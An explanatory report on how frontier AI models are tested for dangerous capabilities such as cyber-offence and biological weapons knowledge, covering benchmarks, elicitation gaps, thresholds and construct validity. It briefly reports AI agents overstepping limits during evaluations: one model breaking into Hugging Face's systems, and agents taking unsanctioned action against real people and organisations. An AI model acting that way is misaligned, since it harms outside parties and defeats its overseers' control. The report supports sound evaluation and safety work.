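# Testing Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: New Controlled Tests and Existing Benchmarks

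## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm or materially help a person cause it. Testers mostly look for skill in attacking computer networks, knowledge that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the ability to complete long tasks without human direction. AI companies run these tests on their own models during development and before release. Outside organisations and government institutes also run them.

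Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) adds that a frontier model also differs from its predecessors in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper argues for focusing on these models because more capable models succeed at more tasks, including harmful ones, and because researchers understand novel models less well.

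A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers extend its abilities with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line or web browser, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. The model and scaffold together form an agent. Breaking into a network takes many steps that build on one another, so a tester who only asks the model questions, without a scaffold, may learn little about what an agent built on it could do.

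A benchmark is a standardised test with fixed questions or tasks and a fixed way of scoring, so people can compare models with one another and over time. A dangerous-capability evaluation often uses benchmark scores, but it also includes other steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the procedure roughly as follows: developers and domain experts work out how a particular harm could come about, evaluators choose or build tests of the abilities that this harm would require, and analysts judge what the results imply about risk.

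### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or restricting who gets access.

A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, so a tester who records the refusal as a failure has measured a safeguard rather than the model's ability. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to separate refusals from real limits of ability when they compare models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for misuse, treats dangerous capability as a potential. It does not measure realised harm, because harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter applied to the output.

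Propensity varies independently of ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of an obedient model that helps a malicious user, which is dangerous without being misaligned (behaving in ways its developers and users don't intend). A model can also break rules while trying to be helpful but lack the skill to do much damage. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb that sets propensity aside at first and treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The developer asks for evidence about behaviour and controls only after this step.

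Calling an ability dangerous is partly a judgement about the world outside the model. CSIS counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so it matters far less to a novice than to a state that already has an enrichment plant. On this view, testers have to specify both the actor and the harm before they can interpret a result.

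### Where the tests came from

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes argued for such tests. Developers already measured bias, truthfulness and toxicity, but very few evaluations addressed harm on a scale such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The researchers proposed two kinds of test, one for dangerous capabilities and one for alignment, by which they meant whether a model tends to use its capabilities to cause harm.

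Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use)
- self-proliferation (escaping its environment, earning money and running further copies or other AI systems)

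The list leaves out broadly useful skills such as browsing the internet, although these also contribute to harm. The worst cases are expected to combine several of the listed capabilities.

At the end of 2023, Google published an early set of results in its technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). The tests covered five areas.

| Area | What Google tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
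| Offensive cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking exercises) with access to a command line; spotting security flaws and fixes in source code | The stronger models solved various entry-level challenges; all struggled with longer exploration and planning; accuracy on source code was notably low |
| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Some successes, mixed results overall |
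| Self-proliferation | Agents attempting difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves | Not close to success on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Whether models would reason about and modify the infrastructure around them when given an incentive | Without hints, the models generally missed the opportunity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Experts' grading of answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of three fields; more than 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards; multiple-choice knowledge questions | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

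Google described these evaluations as an early warning system and promised a more detailed paper. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which covers the same generation of models.

These findings are now out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage.

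### The decision that a test serves

Companies use these tests to help decide how to train and release models. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to respond to worrying results by delaying a planned training run, pausing one in progress, or changing the terms of a model's release. Several large developers have since published safety frameworks with such rules. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or other action.

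OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its abilities would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical when its abilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

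OpenAI had rated earlier models High for cybersecurity. In August 2026, based on preliminary evaluations, it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met that threshold. Two days later it released the model with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted access and had paused some frontier training, including Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. The pause followed an incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so test scores were not the only cause of these measures.

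The thresholds are still changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. In November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, under which developers would show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. One suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity doesn't measure any specific threat, so a developer who relied on it alone would be inferring dangerous abilities from general ones. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations.

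### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence behind such a decision can come from existing material, a new run of an old test, or a new test. These sources differ mainly in how much of the set-up the evaluator controls.

An analyst can judge a model without running it, by reading published scores, usage records and incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to reason from this material, called relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer already considered safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. Usage records show what real users do, but they only cover past use. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that experience from past releases informs it about existing risks, while a new kind of risk may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

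An evaluator who runs a fixed public question set afresh has more control, since they can choose the prompt and the number of attempts, though they can't choose the questions. Two common sets in biology are LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests knowledge related to what a malicious actor might seek. Such runs are quick and easy to compare, but the answers may have leaked into the model's training data. *FUSE* therefore requires checks for contamination before a score is interpreted as ability.

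The most demanding option is to write new tasks, run them under controlled conditions and try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Some of these tests target a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe would-be attackers currently lack and cannot succeed without. Others simulate much of the threat from start to finish, for example by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not on a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Shevlane and colleagues mention a less demanding example from Google DeepMind, a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word. These tests take experts' time, and their realism is limited because, as CSIS points out, safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

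Existing scores, records and fixed public question sets are passive evidence. A new test in which the evaluator sets the conditions and tries to draw out the behaviour in question is an active test. The new run of a public question set is a borderline case, but it belongs with passive evidence here because the questions existed before anyone thought of putting them to this model. ("Active testing" is also the name of an unrelated statistical method for choosing which test items to label, which *Active Testing* (2021) introduced and which Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, extended to language models.)

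Developers combine the two. OpenAI, for example, plans to use scalable evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, along with periodic deeper investigations to check that the scalable evaluations are still accurate.

### Why one score is a lower bound

Suppose that a set-up, *c*, fixes everything about how someone runs a model on a given set of tasks: the prompt, the scaffold and tools, the number of attempts, the token budget (how much text the model may read and produce) and any further training. Let *S(c)* be the model's true average score under that set-up, and let *C* be the collection of all set-ups that an attacker could use. The attacker's best result is the maximum of *S* over *C*. For any set-up *c* in *C*, then:

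*S(c)* ≤ max *S(c′)*, taken over every *c′* in *C*

No set-up can score higher than the best one available to an attacker, so a test score is a lower bound on what an attacker could reach. A score of 60% shows that an attacker could reach at least 60%, but a score of 5% doesn't rule out an attacker reaching 100%. Trying more set-ups and keeping the best score can raise the lower bound, but it doesn't establish an upper one.

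*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a large elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score in one test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Another project, Naptime, then ran the same model with a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The gap was at least 95 percentage points, and no one could have inferred it from the original score alone.

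The inequality holds only if the attacker could use the tested set-up. A company can fine-tune its own model (train it further for a purpose) or test a version without safety training. Outsiders may be unable to do either, so the company's test score may exceed any they could obtain. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle rule out misuse, but only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that this is true of current evaluations. Evaluators would also lose most of this advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The advantage gives no protection against a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

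A developer who claims to have matched attackers' elicitation efforts therefore needs to say who those attackers are and what resources they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to scale its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in each threat model. It scores this promise at 75% and calls for more detail on what those resources are and how much computing power goes into fine-tuning.

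Passing scores call for caution too, and Barnett and Thiergart go a little too far when they write that completing a task conclusively establishes the ability. An observed score only estimates *S(c)*, so luck can push it too high, and a model that has seen the answers in training can pass without the skill being tested. Even a genuine pass sets a lower bound on ability only for the tasks tested. How far it carries over to an attack on a real target depends on how well the tasks represent such an attack, which the inequality cannot establish.

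## Can existing benchmarks and records answer the question?

A low benchmark score does not show how much more an attacker could get out of a model, but benchmarks have more modest uses. Fixed question sets take few resources to run, so developers can use them to pick out the models that need closer study, follow trends, and compare a new model with existing ones.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a good example of such a comparison. Reflection AI was about to release Beam as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, and wanted to know whether it would add to the danger from open-weight models already available. It ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models through the same biology tests, three times each. Partly because of these scores, it rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable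 open-weight models.

With this approach, the developer doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the models are in absolute terms, which is much harder. But any mistake about the older models carries over to the new one. And if each new model is only slightly stronger than the last, every one will pass, even if the total increase across the series is large.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Experts worked out the stages of an attack in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker would need. Because publishing the most hazardous facts would have helped attackers, the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related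 to them or forms one component of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that experts considered sensitive.

This design assumes that a model that answers questions about the safer material well also tends to answer questions about the dangerous material well. The researchers checked the assumption with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open models had similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, before and after the researchers trained them to lose hazardous knowledge. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, though only in biology and only for two models far weaker than today's.

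Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 81.6% in biology, 51.8% in cybersecurity and 59.7% in chemistry. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They suggest that models scoring above a threshold should get fuller testing, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts.

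The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, comes closer to laboratory experience. It focuses on troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that maintains it, says it covers fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people pick up in the lab and seldom write down.

In the format that Reflection AI used, a question lists between four and ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. If *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, *Ŝᵢ* is the set that the model selects, and *N* is the number of questions, then:

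accuracy = (number of questions for which *Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*) / *N*

There is no partial credit, so guessing helps much less than it does on WMDP. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

When the test came out, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version with 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. On those 107, Reflection AI reports scores of 21.1% for experts, 52% for Beam and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that OpenAI model a score of about 54% without the Codex scaffold, but the questions may differ, so the scores don't show which model is ahead.

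If we treat the 107 questions as a random sample of all the questions we could ask, the standard error on a score near 50% is almost five percentage points. GLM-5.2's 4.4-point lead over Beam could therefore easily be due to the choice of questions, but the gap of about 30 points between Beam and the experts is far too large for that.

Refusals also complicate the scores, because published results often don't show how much of a model's failure is due to refusal. Reflection AI marked every response that didn't match the answer key as wrong, including refusals. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with no system-level guardrails and no learned tendency to refuse.

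### What a high score leaves open

Beam outscored the human reference on all four of Reflection AI's knowledge tests. Reflection AI also gave the models two sets of ten DNA-design problems to solve as agents with software tools.

| Test | Beam's score | Human reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
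| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| First DNA-design task | 82.1% | None given | 11th |
| Second DNA-design task | 27.9% | None given | 11th |

Beam came first on practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens and eleventh on both agent tasks. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored slightly below Beam on the VCT, at 50.5%, but reached 46.2% on the second design task. Ten problems are too few for a reliable ranking, but an analyst with only the knowledge scores would have expected Beam to do better on the design tasks.

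Reflection AI then gave ten novices access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, and asked them to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure on paper. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, although both models do far better than experts on the VCT. The trial had no group without a model, so it didn't measure how much either model helped. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared people with and without models in another study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. An analyst can't use a question set to predict which of these results will occur, because it doesn't measure what people manage to do with the answers.

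### Predicting a dangerous skill from general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. An analyst can use this pattern to predict a score that nobody has measured yet. Let *xᵢⱼ* be the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, after putting all the benchmarks on a common scale. The analyst first combines the scores into a single measure of general ability:

*gᵢ* = *w₁xᵢ₁* + *w₂xᵢ₂* + … + *wₖxᵢₖ*

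One common method, principal component analysis, picks the weights *w* so that *g* captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. The analyst then takes models whose score *y* on a harder task is known, and fits a curve:

*yᵢ* = *f*(*gᵢ*) + *eᵢ*

Here *f* is the typical relationship and *eᵢ* is the amount by which model *i* departs from it. To predict a new model's score on the harder task, the analyst computes its *g* from ordinary benchmarks and reads the predicted score off the curve. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al., 2024) developed this approach. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used a similar common factor to examine which safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI has a ready-made general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes it as an aggregate measure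 calibrated on about 165 models, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 points.

If *f* is stable, a developer can estimate a hazardous skill from harmless tests, perhaps before anyone has built a test of the skill itself. But safety decisions depend on the models that depart furthest from the curve. A model with extra training in one field could have an unusually large *eᵢ*, which its average score would hide. The values of *y* also come from particular tests, so if testers used weak scaffolds on the older models, the curve predicts how the new model would do with a weak scaffold. And a new frontier model often scores higher than every model used to fit the curve, in a range where nobody has checked the curve's shape.

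Trends over time have the same weakness. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete half the time without help, using experts' estimates of how long each task would take a human expert. If this length is *L₀* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be:

*L(t)* = *L₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In December 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so progress could have been faster. At that rate, if the best model can handle one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could handle tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes. If the doubling time were four months, the successor could handle eight-hour tasks, and a developer who had planned safeguards around the slower rate would be unprepared.

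In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. That spring it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed significant improvement on AISI's simulations of multi-step cyber-attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. AISI had warned the previous December that its trends were not a forecast, so anyone who used them as one is at fault. Extending the trend to an untested model is a passive method, even though the trend's data came from active tests.

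Some of the trend may also come from how AISI runs its tests. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task. AISI later found that raising the cap changes both the models' measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. Two analysts who set different caps could therefore find different trends in the same models.

### How question sets decay

A question set can stop working even if nobody changes it. One cause is contamination of the training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk for WMDP, since they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that developers had probably also used for training. Researchers can also expose questions by testing models with them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies which found that researchers had put about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT-type models within a year.

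A hazardous-knowledge score is still partly informative when the test is contaminated, because a model that has memorised a dangerous fact does know it and can pass it on to a user. But memorisation makes the score weaker evidence of what the model knows about the much larger body of knowledge the questions represent. Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after the model's training data ends, which helps until those questions become public too.

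Faulty questions undermine a benchmark more directly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models saw only the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. All three chose correctly on the same 405 items, or 31.81%. Independent guessing would have produced about 20 such items. Something in the options, perhaps their wording or length, was giving the answers away.

A model that picked up on those clues and guessed on the remaining 868 questions would score about 49% without any of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Someone who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that it knew a good deal of hazardous biology. The researchers released a version without the 405 items. WMDP has also changed in other ways. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a set of about 3,670 questions, down from 4,157, so scores from different years may not come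 from the same test.

Scoring can also make a model look weaker than it is. In the VCT and two similar tests, models had to answer in a set format, and some copied a placeholder symbol from the software's instructions, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed this and removed the symbol before scoring, but published scores seldom come with a note on whether anyone checked for such errors.

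Benchmarks also saturate when the best models score so close to full marks that the scores no longer separate them. The charts in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* show this in biology. Models were mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023, then overtook them and approached the maximum on most of the public multiple-choice sets. The VCT was an exception at the time. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

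A perfect score is still strong evidence that Astra has the ability, but it can't show how much further the ability extends or whether the next model has more of it. OpenAI recorded a success rate of 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, where nobody had planted the flaws in advance. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the top-level ones. These tests leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but someone had to build them after the older ones became too easy.

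Saturation can also make trends hard to interpret. AISI compared simple scaffolds with the best ones available for SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since narrowed, and AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has too few difficult tasks left. Developers still report results on the older benchmarks. For example, xAI lists both WMDP and the VCT in its model card for Grok 4.6, a 2026 model.

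### What usage and incident records prove

Records of real use concern real people with real aims, so they avoid a big problem with question sets, which is that the tasks may be unrealistic. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. One well-documented case of this kind is enough to show that such misuse is possible, whether or not benchmarks are realistic.

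Like other records of past use, records of a model's misuse don't yet exist when the developer must decide whether to release it, because an unreleased model has no outside users.

An absence of incidents is harder still to interpret. If a company reviews *n* independent uses and finds no serious misuse, it can use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such misuse is below about 3/*n*. For a million uses, that is fewer than about three cases per million. But the calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every case and that future users will resemble past ones. It also only limits how often people misuse the model, while the developer needs to know what the most capable attacker could do with it. A single successful attack could do enormous harm without changing the average rate much.

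Safeguards also affect the record. If a filter blocks most harmful requests, a low incident count may reflect how well the filter works rather than what the model can do. People can run copies of an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't see any logs.

Some of the most informative incidents happen during testing. AISI discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The record of this incident exists only because AISI was running a test.

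### The argument for active tests

The case for creating new conditions can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger from a model depends on what a determined user could draw out of it.
2. Existing scores and records mostly come from conditions that people chose for other purposes, or from ordinary use.
3. A model that does badly under those conditions may do much better under others.
4. So a low score under existing conditions doesn't put an upper limit on the dangerous ability, and a developer who wants to rule it out has to look for it under conditions meant to bring it out.

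The first premise needs a qualification for models that only the developer can run, because what the model might do by itself also matters. Gringras and Salahshoor provide support for the second premise. They examined academic studies of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that the median study tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best one publicly available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers give no test date, and the gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that give one and whose models have an index score. Papers often omit model settings too. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclose whether reasoning was switched on.

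These figures describe academic papers. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own new model can avoid the delay and turn reasoning on, so the second premise is weaker for a careful new run than for a survey of published results.

WMDP provides an example of the third premise. Li and colleagues used further training to remove hazardous knowledge from models, which lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. They then tried to reverse the effect in a related model by training it on cybersecurity text, and its cybersecurity score recovered. It's unclear whether this training restored the old knowledge or taught it again, but the difference matters little to an attacker who can do the same. The example applies only where attackers can train the model, as they can once its weights are public.

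A low score can be good evidence that a model is harmless without setting an upper limit on its ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that 5% of dangerous models would score this low, and that 90% of harmless ones would. After seeing the score, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 1.4%. The 5% is the weakest of these assumptions. To find out how often dangerous models score low, someone has to take low-scoring models and try hard to draw the ability out of them, which is an active test.

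Cost is a reasonable objection to new controlled tests. A developer with a small model may learn all it needs from a few hundred questions. Li and colleagues' idea of using a question set to flag models for further testing could save money on weak models. It no longer helps much with strong ones, because a screen saves money only if some models score low enough to skip further testing. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the human reference is 31%, and the lowest of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored 48.3%, so a threshold set at the level of human experts would have flagged all of them.

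Active tests can also create hazards. A realistic weapons task may produce dangerous instructions, and an agent with hacking tools may escape its test environment, as AISI's incident shows. Testers can isolate the environment better and keep the tasks private, as AISI does with the details of its high-risk tasks, but outsiders then can't check the results. Li and colleagues made WMDP public partly for this reason. They also complained that private evaluations cover only a few routes to harm, so a model might pass them all and still be dangerous in some other way. A public question set can cover more of these routes, which is a good reason to keep using one alongside deeper tests.

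The hardest objection to answer is that the active test may be unvalidated too. A new task can be unrealistic, too small or badly marked, and the effort of building it doesn't make its result more accurate. Reflection AI's trial of 20 novices had no laboratory check, and one participant accounted for about 85% of the total score in the Kimi K3 group. Validation is possible, however. AISI scored AI-written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, then had selected protocols tried in a real laboratory to check that the scale measured feasibility. Without such a check, a developer has no general reason to trust a new test over a well-made old one.

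## How does a threat become a test that measures the right thing?

Designers can give people reasons to trust a new test by tracing every part of it back to the threat. This requires a chain of claims, any of which can be wrong. Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a hospital's computers, and a developer wants to know whether its model would help.

| Link in the chain | Hospital example | Evidence that the link holds |
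|---|---|---|
| Actor and harm | A group with some programming skill wants to disable the hospital's computers | Police records of similar groups attacking similar targets |
| Steps to the harm | Enter the network, find the important machines, take control of them, disable them | Reconstructions of past attacks that follow the same steps |
| Step that now stops the actor | The group gets in but can't take control of other machines | Past attacks that failed at this point |
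| Ability that would remove the obstacle | Finding and using weaknesses in an unfamiliar network | Groups that recruit someone with this skill start to succeed |
| Task that needs the ability | Take control of a marked machine in a simulated network | People with the skill succeed, and people without it fail |
| Scoring rule | A pass for reading a secret file on that machine | Experts who read the logs agree with the automatic score |
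| Human baseline | The success rate of professionals with the same tools and time | The professionals really have the skill and try hard |
| Threshold | The model passes half of its attempts | An estimate of how much a model at this level would raise the group's chance of success |

Each link depends on the ones above it. If the group actually fails because it can't enter the network, a model could pass the simulated task without making the hospital any less safe.

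CSIS compares the early links to a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise and resources the actor uses to reach it. A government or a trained expert starts with more of both than a novice. CSIS also wants evaluators to report which physical constraints and human tasks remain after the model has helped, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

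For biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly calls for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. This is harder than in cybersecurity, where investigators can study many network intrusions to see where attackers get stuck. Far fewer biological attacks have been attempted, so test designers have to rely more on expert opinion for the early links.

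### Scores, baselines and thresholds

The later steps in turning a threat into a test are easier to check. *FUSE*, a misuse-testing framework, used a language model to score how actionable other models' answers to hazardous questions were, out of 100. Three experts then scored 50 of the same answers without seeing the automatic scores. The experts agreed closely with one another and gave an average of about 42, while the automatic judge gave 60.4. With a threshold of 50, the average answer would have been above it by the judge's scores but below it by the experts'. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), so *FUSE* uses its scores to compare models, not as absolute measures of risk.

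Human baselines need the same scrutiny. AISI reports that models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. The experts scored 38%, so a model 60% better scores about 61%, which is impressive but far from full marks. AISI recruited people with PhDs or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may know little about laboratory work, so readers need to know how many took part before treating the baseline as a measure of practical expertise.

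The threshold is often the least well-supported step in turning a threat into a test. Anthropic ran a trial that measured how much its model Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It set its risk threshold at five times uplift, meaning that people with the model did at least five times as well as people without it. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* repeats Epoch AI's complaint that it's unclear where such thresholds come from. A multiplier means little without the attacker's starting chance of success, since a fivefold rise from 1 in 10,000 gives only 1 in 2,000, while a fivefold rise from 1 in 10 gives 1 in 2. To justify the threshold, a developer would need to estimate the starting chance and how many people might try.

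### What is construct validity?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as personality. These traits are constructs, theoretical quantities that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Because there is no perfect measure to compare the test with, researchers check whether its scores relate to other observations as their theory of the construct predicts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this approach in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too.

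In 1995, Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores. On this view, a biology test can support the conclusion that a model knows the background science without supporting the conclusion that it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Messick also described two general ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something else, such as skill at following an awkward answer format.

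Researchers distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and four of them matter most here.

Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the important parts of the ability. *FUSE* measures hazardous chemical and biological knowledge with a bank of 3,773 multiple-choice questions, but only 304 of them (8%) are specific to a hazard. The rest test prerequisite science. *FUSE* also scores the models on the 304 questions alone. The ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.93, but most models scored lower, by up to 7.3 percentage points. The full bank therefore ranks models on this knowledge reasonably well but tends to overstate how much of it they have.

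If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Such agreement is called convergent evidence. *Quantifying construct validity* gives the example that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate to some degree. But two tests can also agree because they share a flaw, so agreement isn't proof. For example, two multiple-choice biology tests might agree because both have answer options that give away the correct choice.

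Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not simply measure some other ability. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, for example, correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A high score might therefore partly reflect general ability, and a researcher tracking situational awareness would have to separate the two.

For safety, the most important evidence is whether test scores predict what happens outside the test. AISI's laboratory check on AI-written protocols is an example, and Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes similar work at SecureBio. Even these checks cover only some of the steps that lead to harm. Non-experts with a model were much better at writing a feasible protocol in AISI's study, but CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed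 several stages of the work. Good written instructions may therefore not predict success in the laboratory.

### How well do existing benchmarks define what they measure?

Many benchmark designers never gather such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, carried out with 29 expert reviewers. The review recorded how each benchmark's designers defined the ability being tested, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their claims.

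Most benchmark designers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

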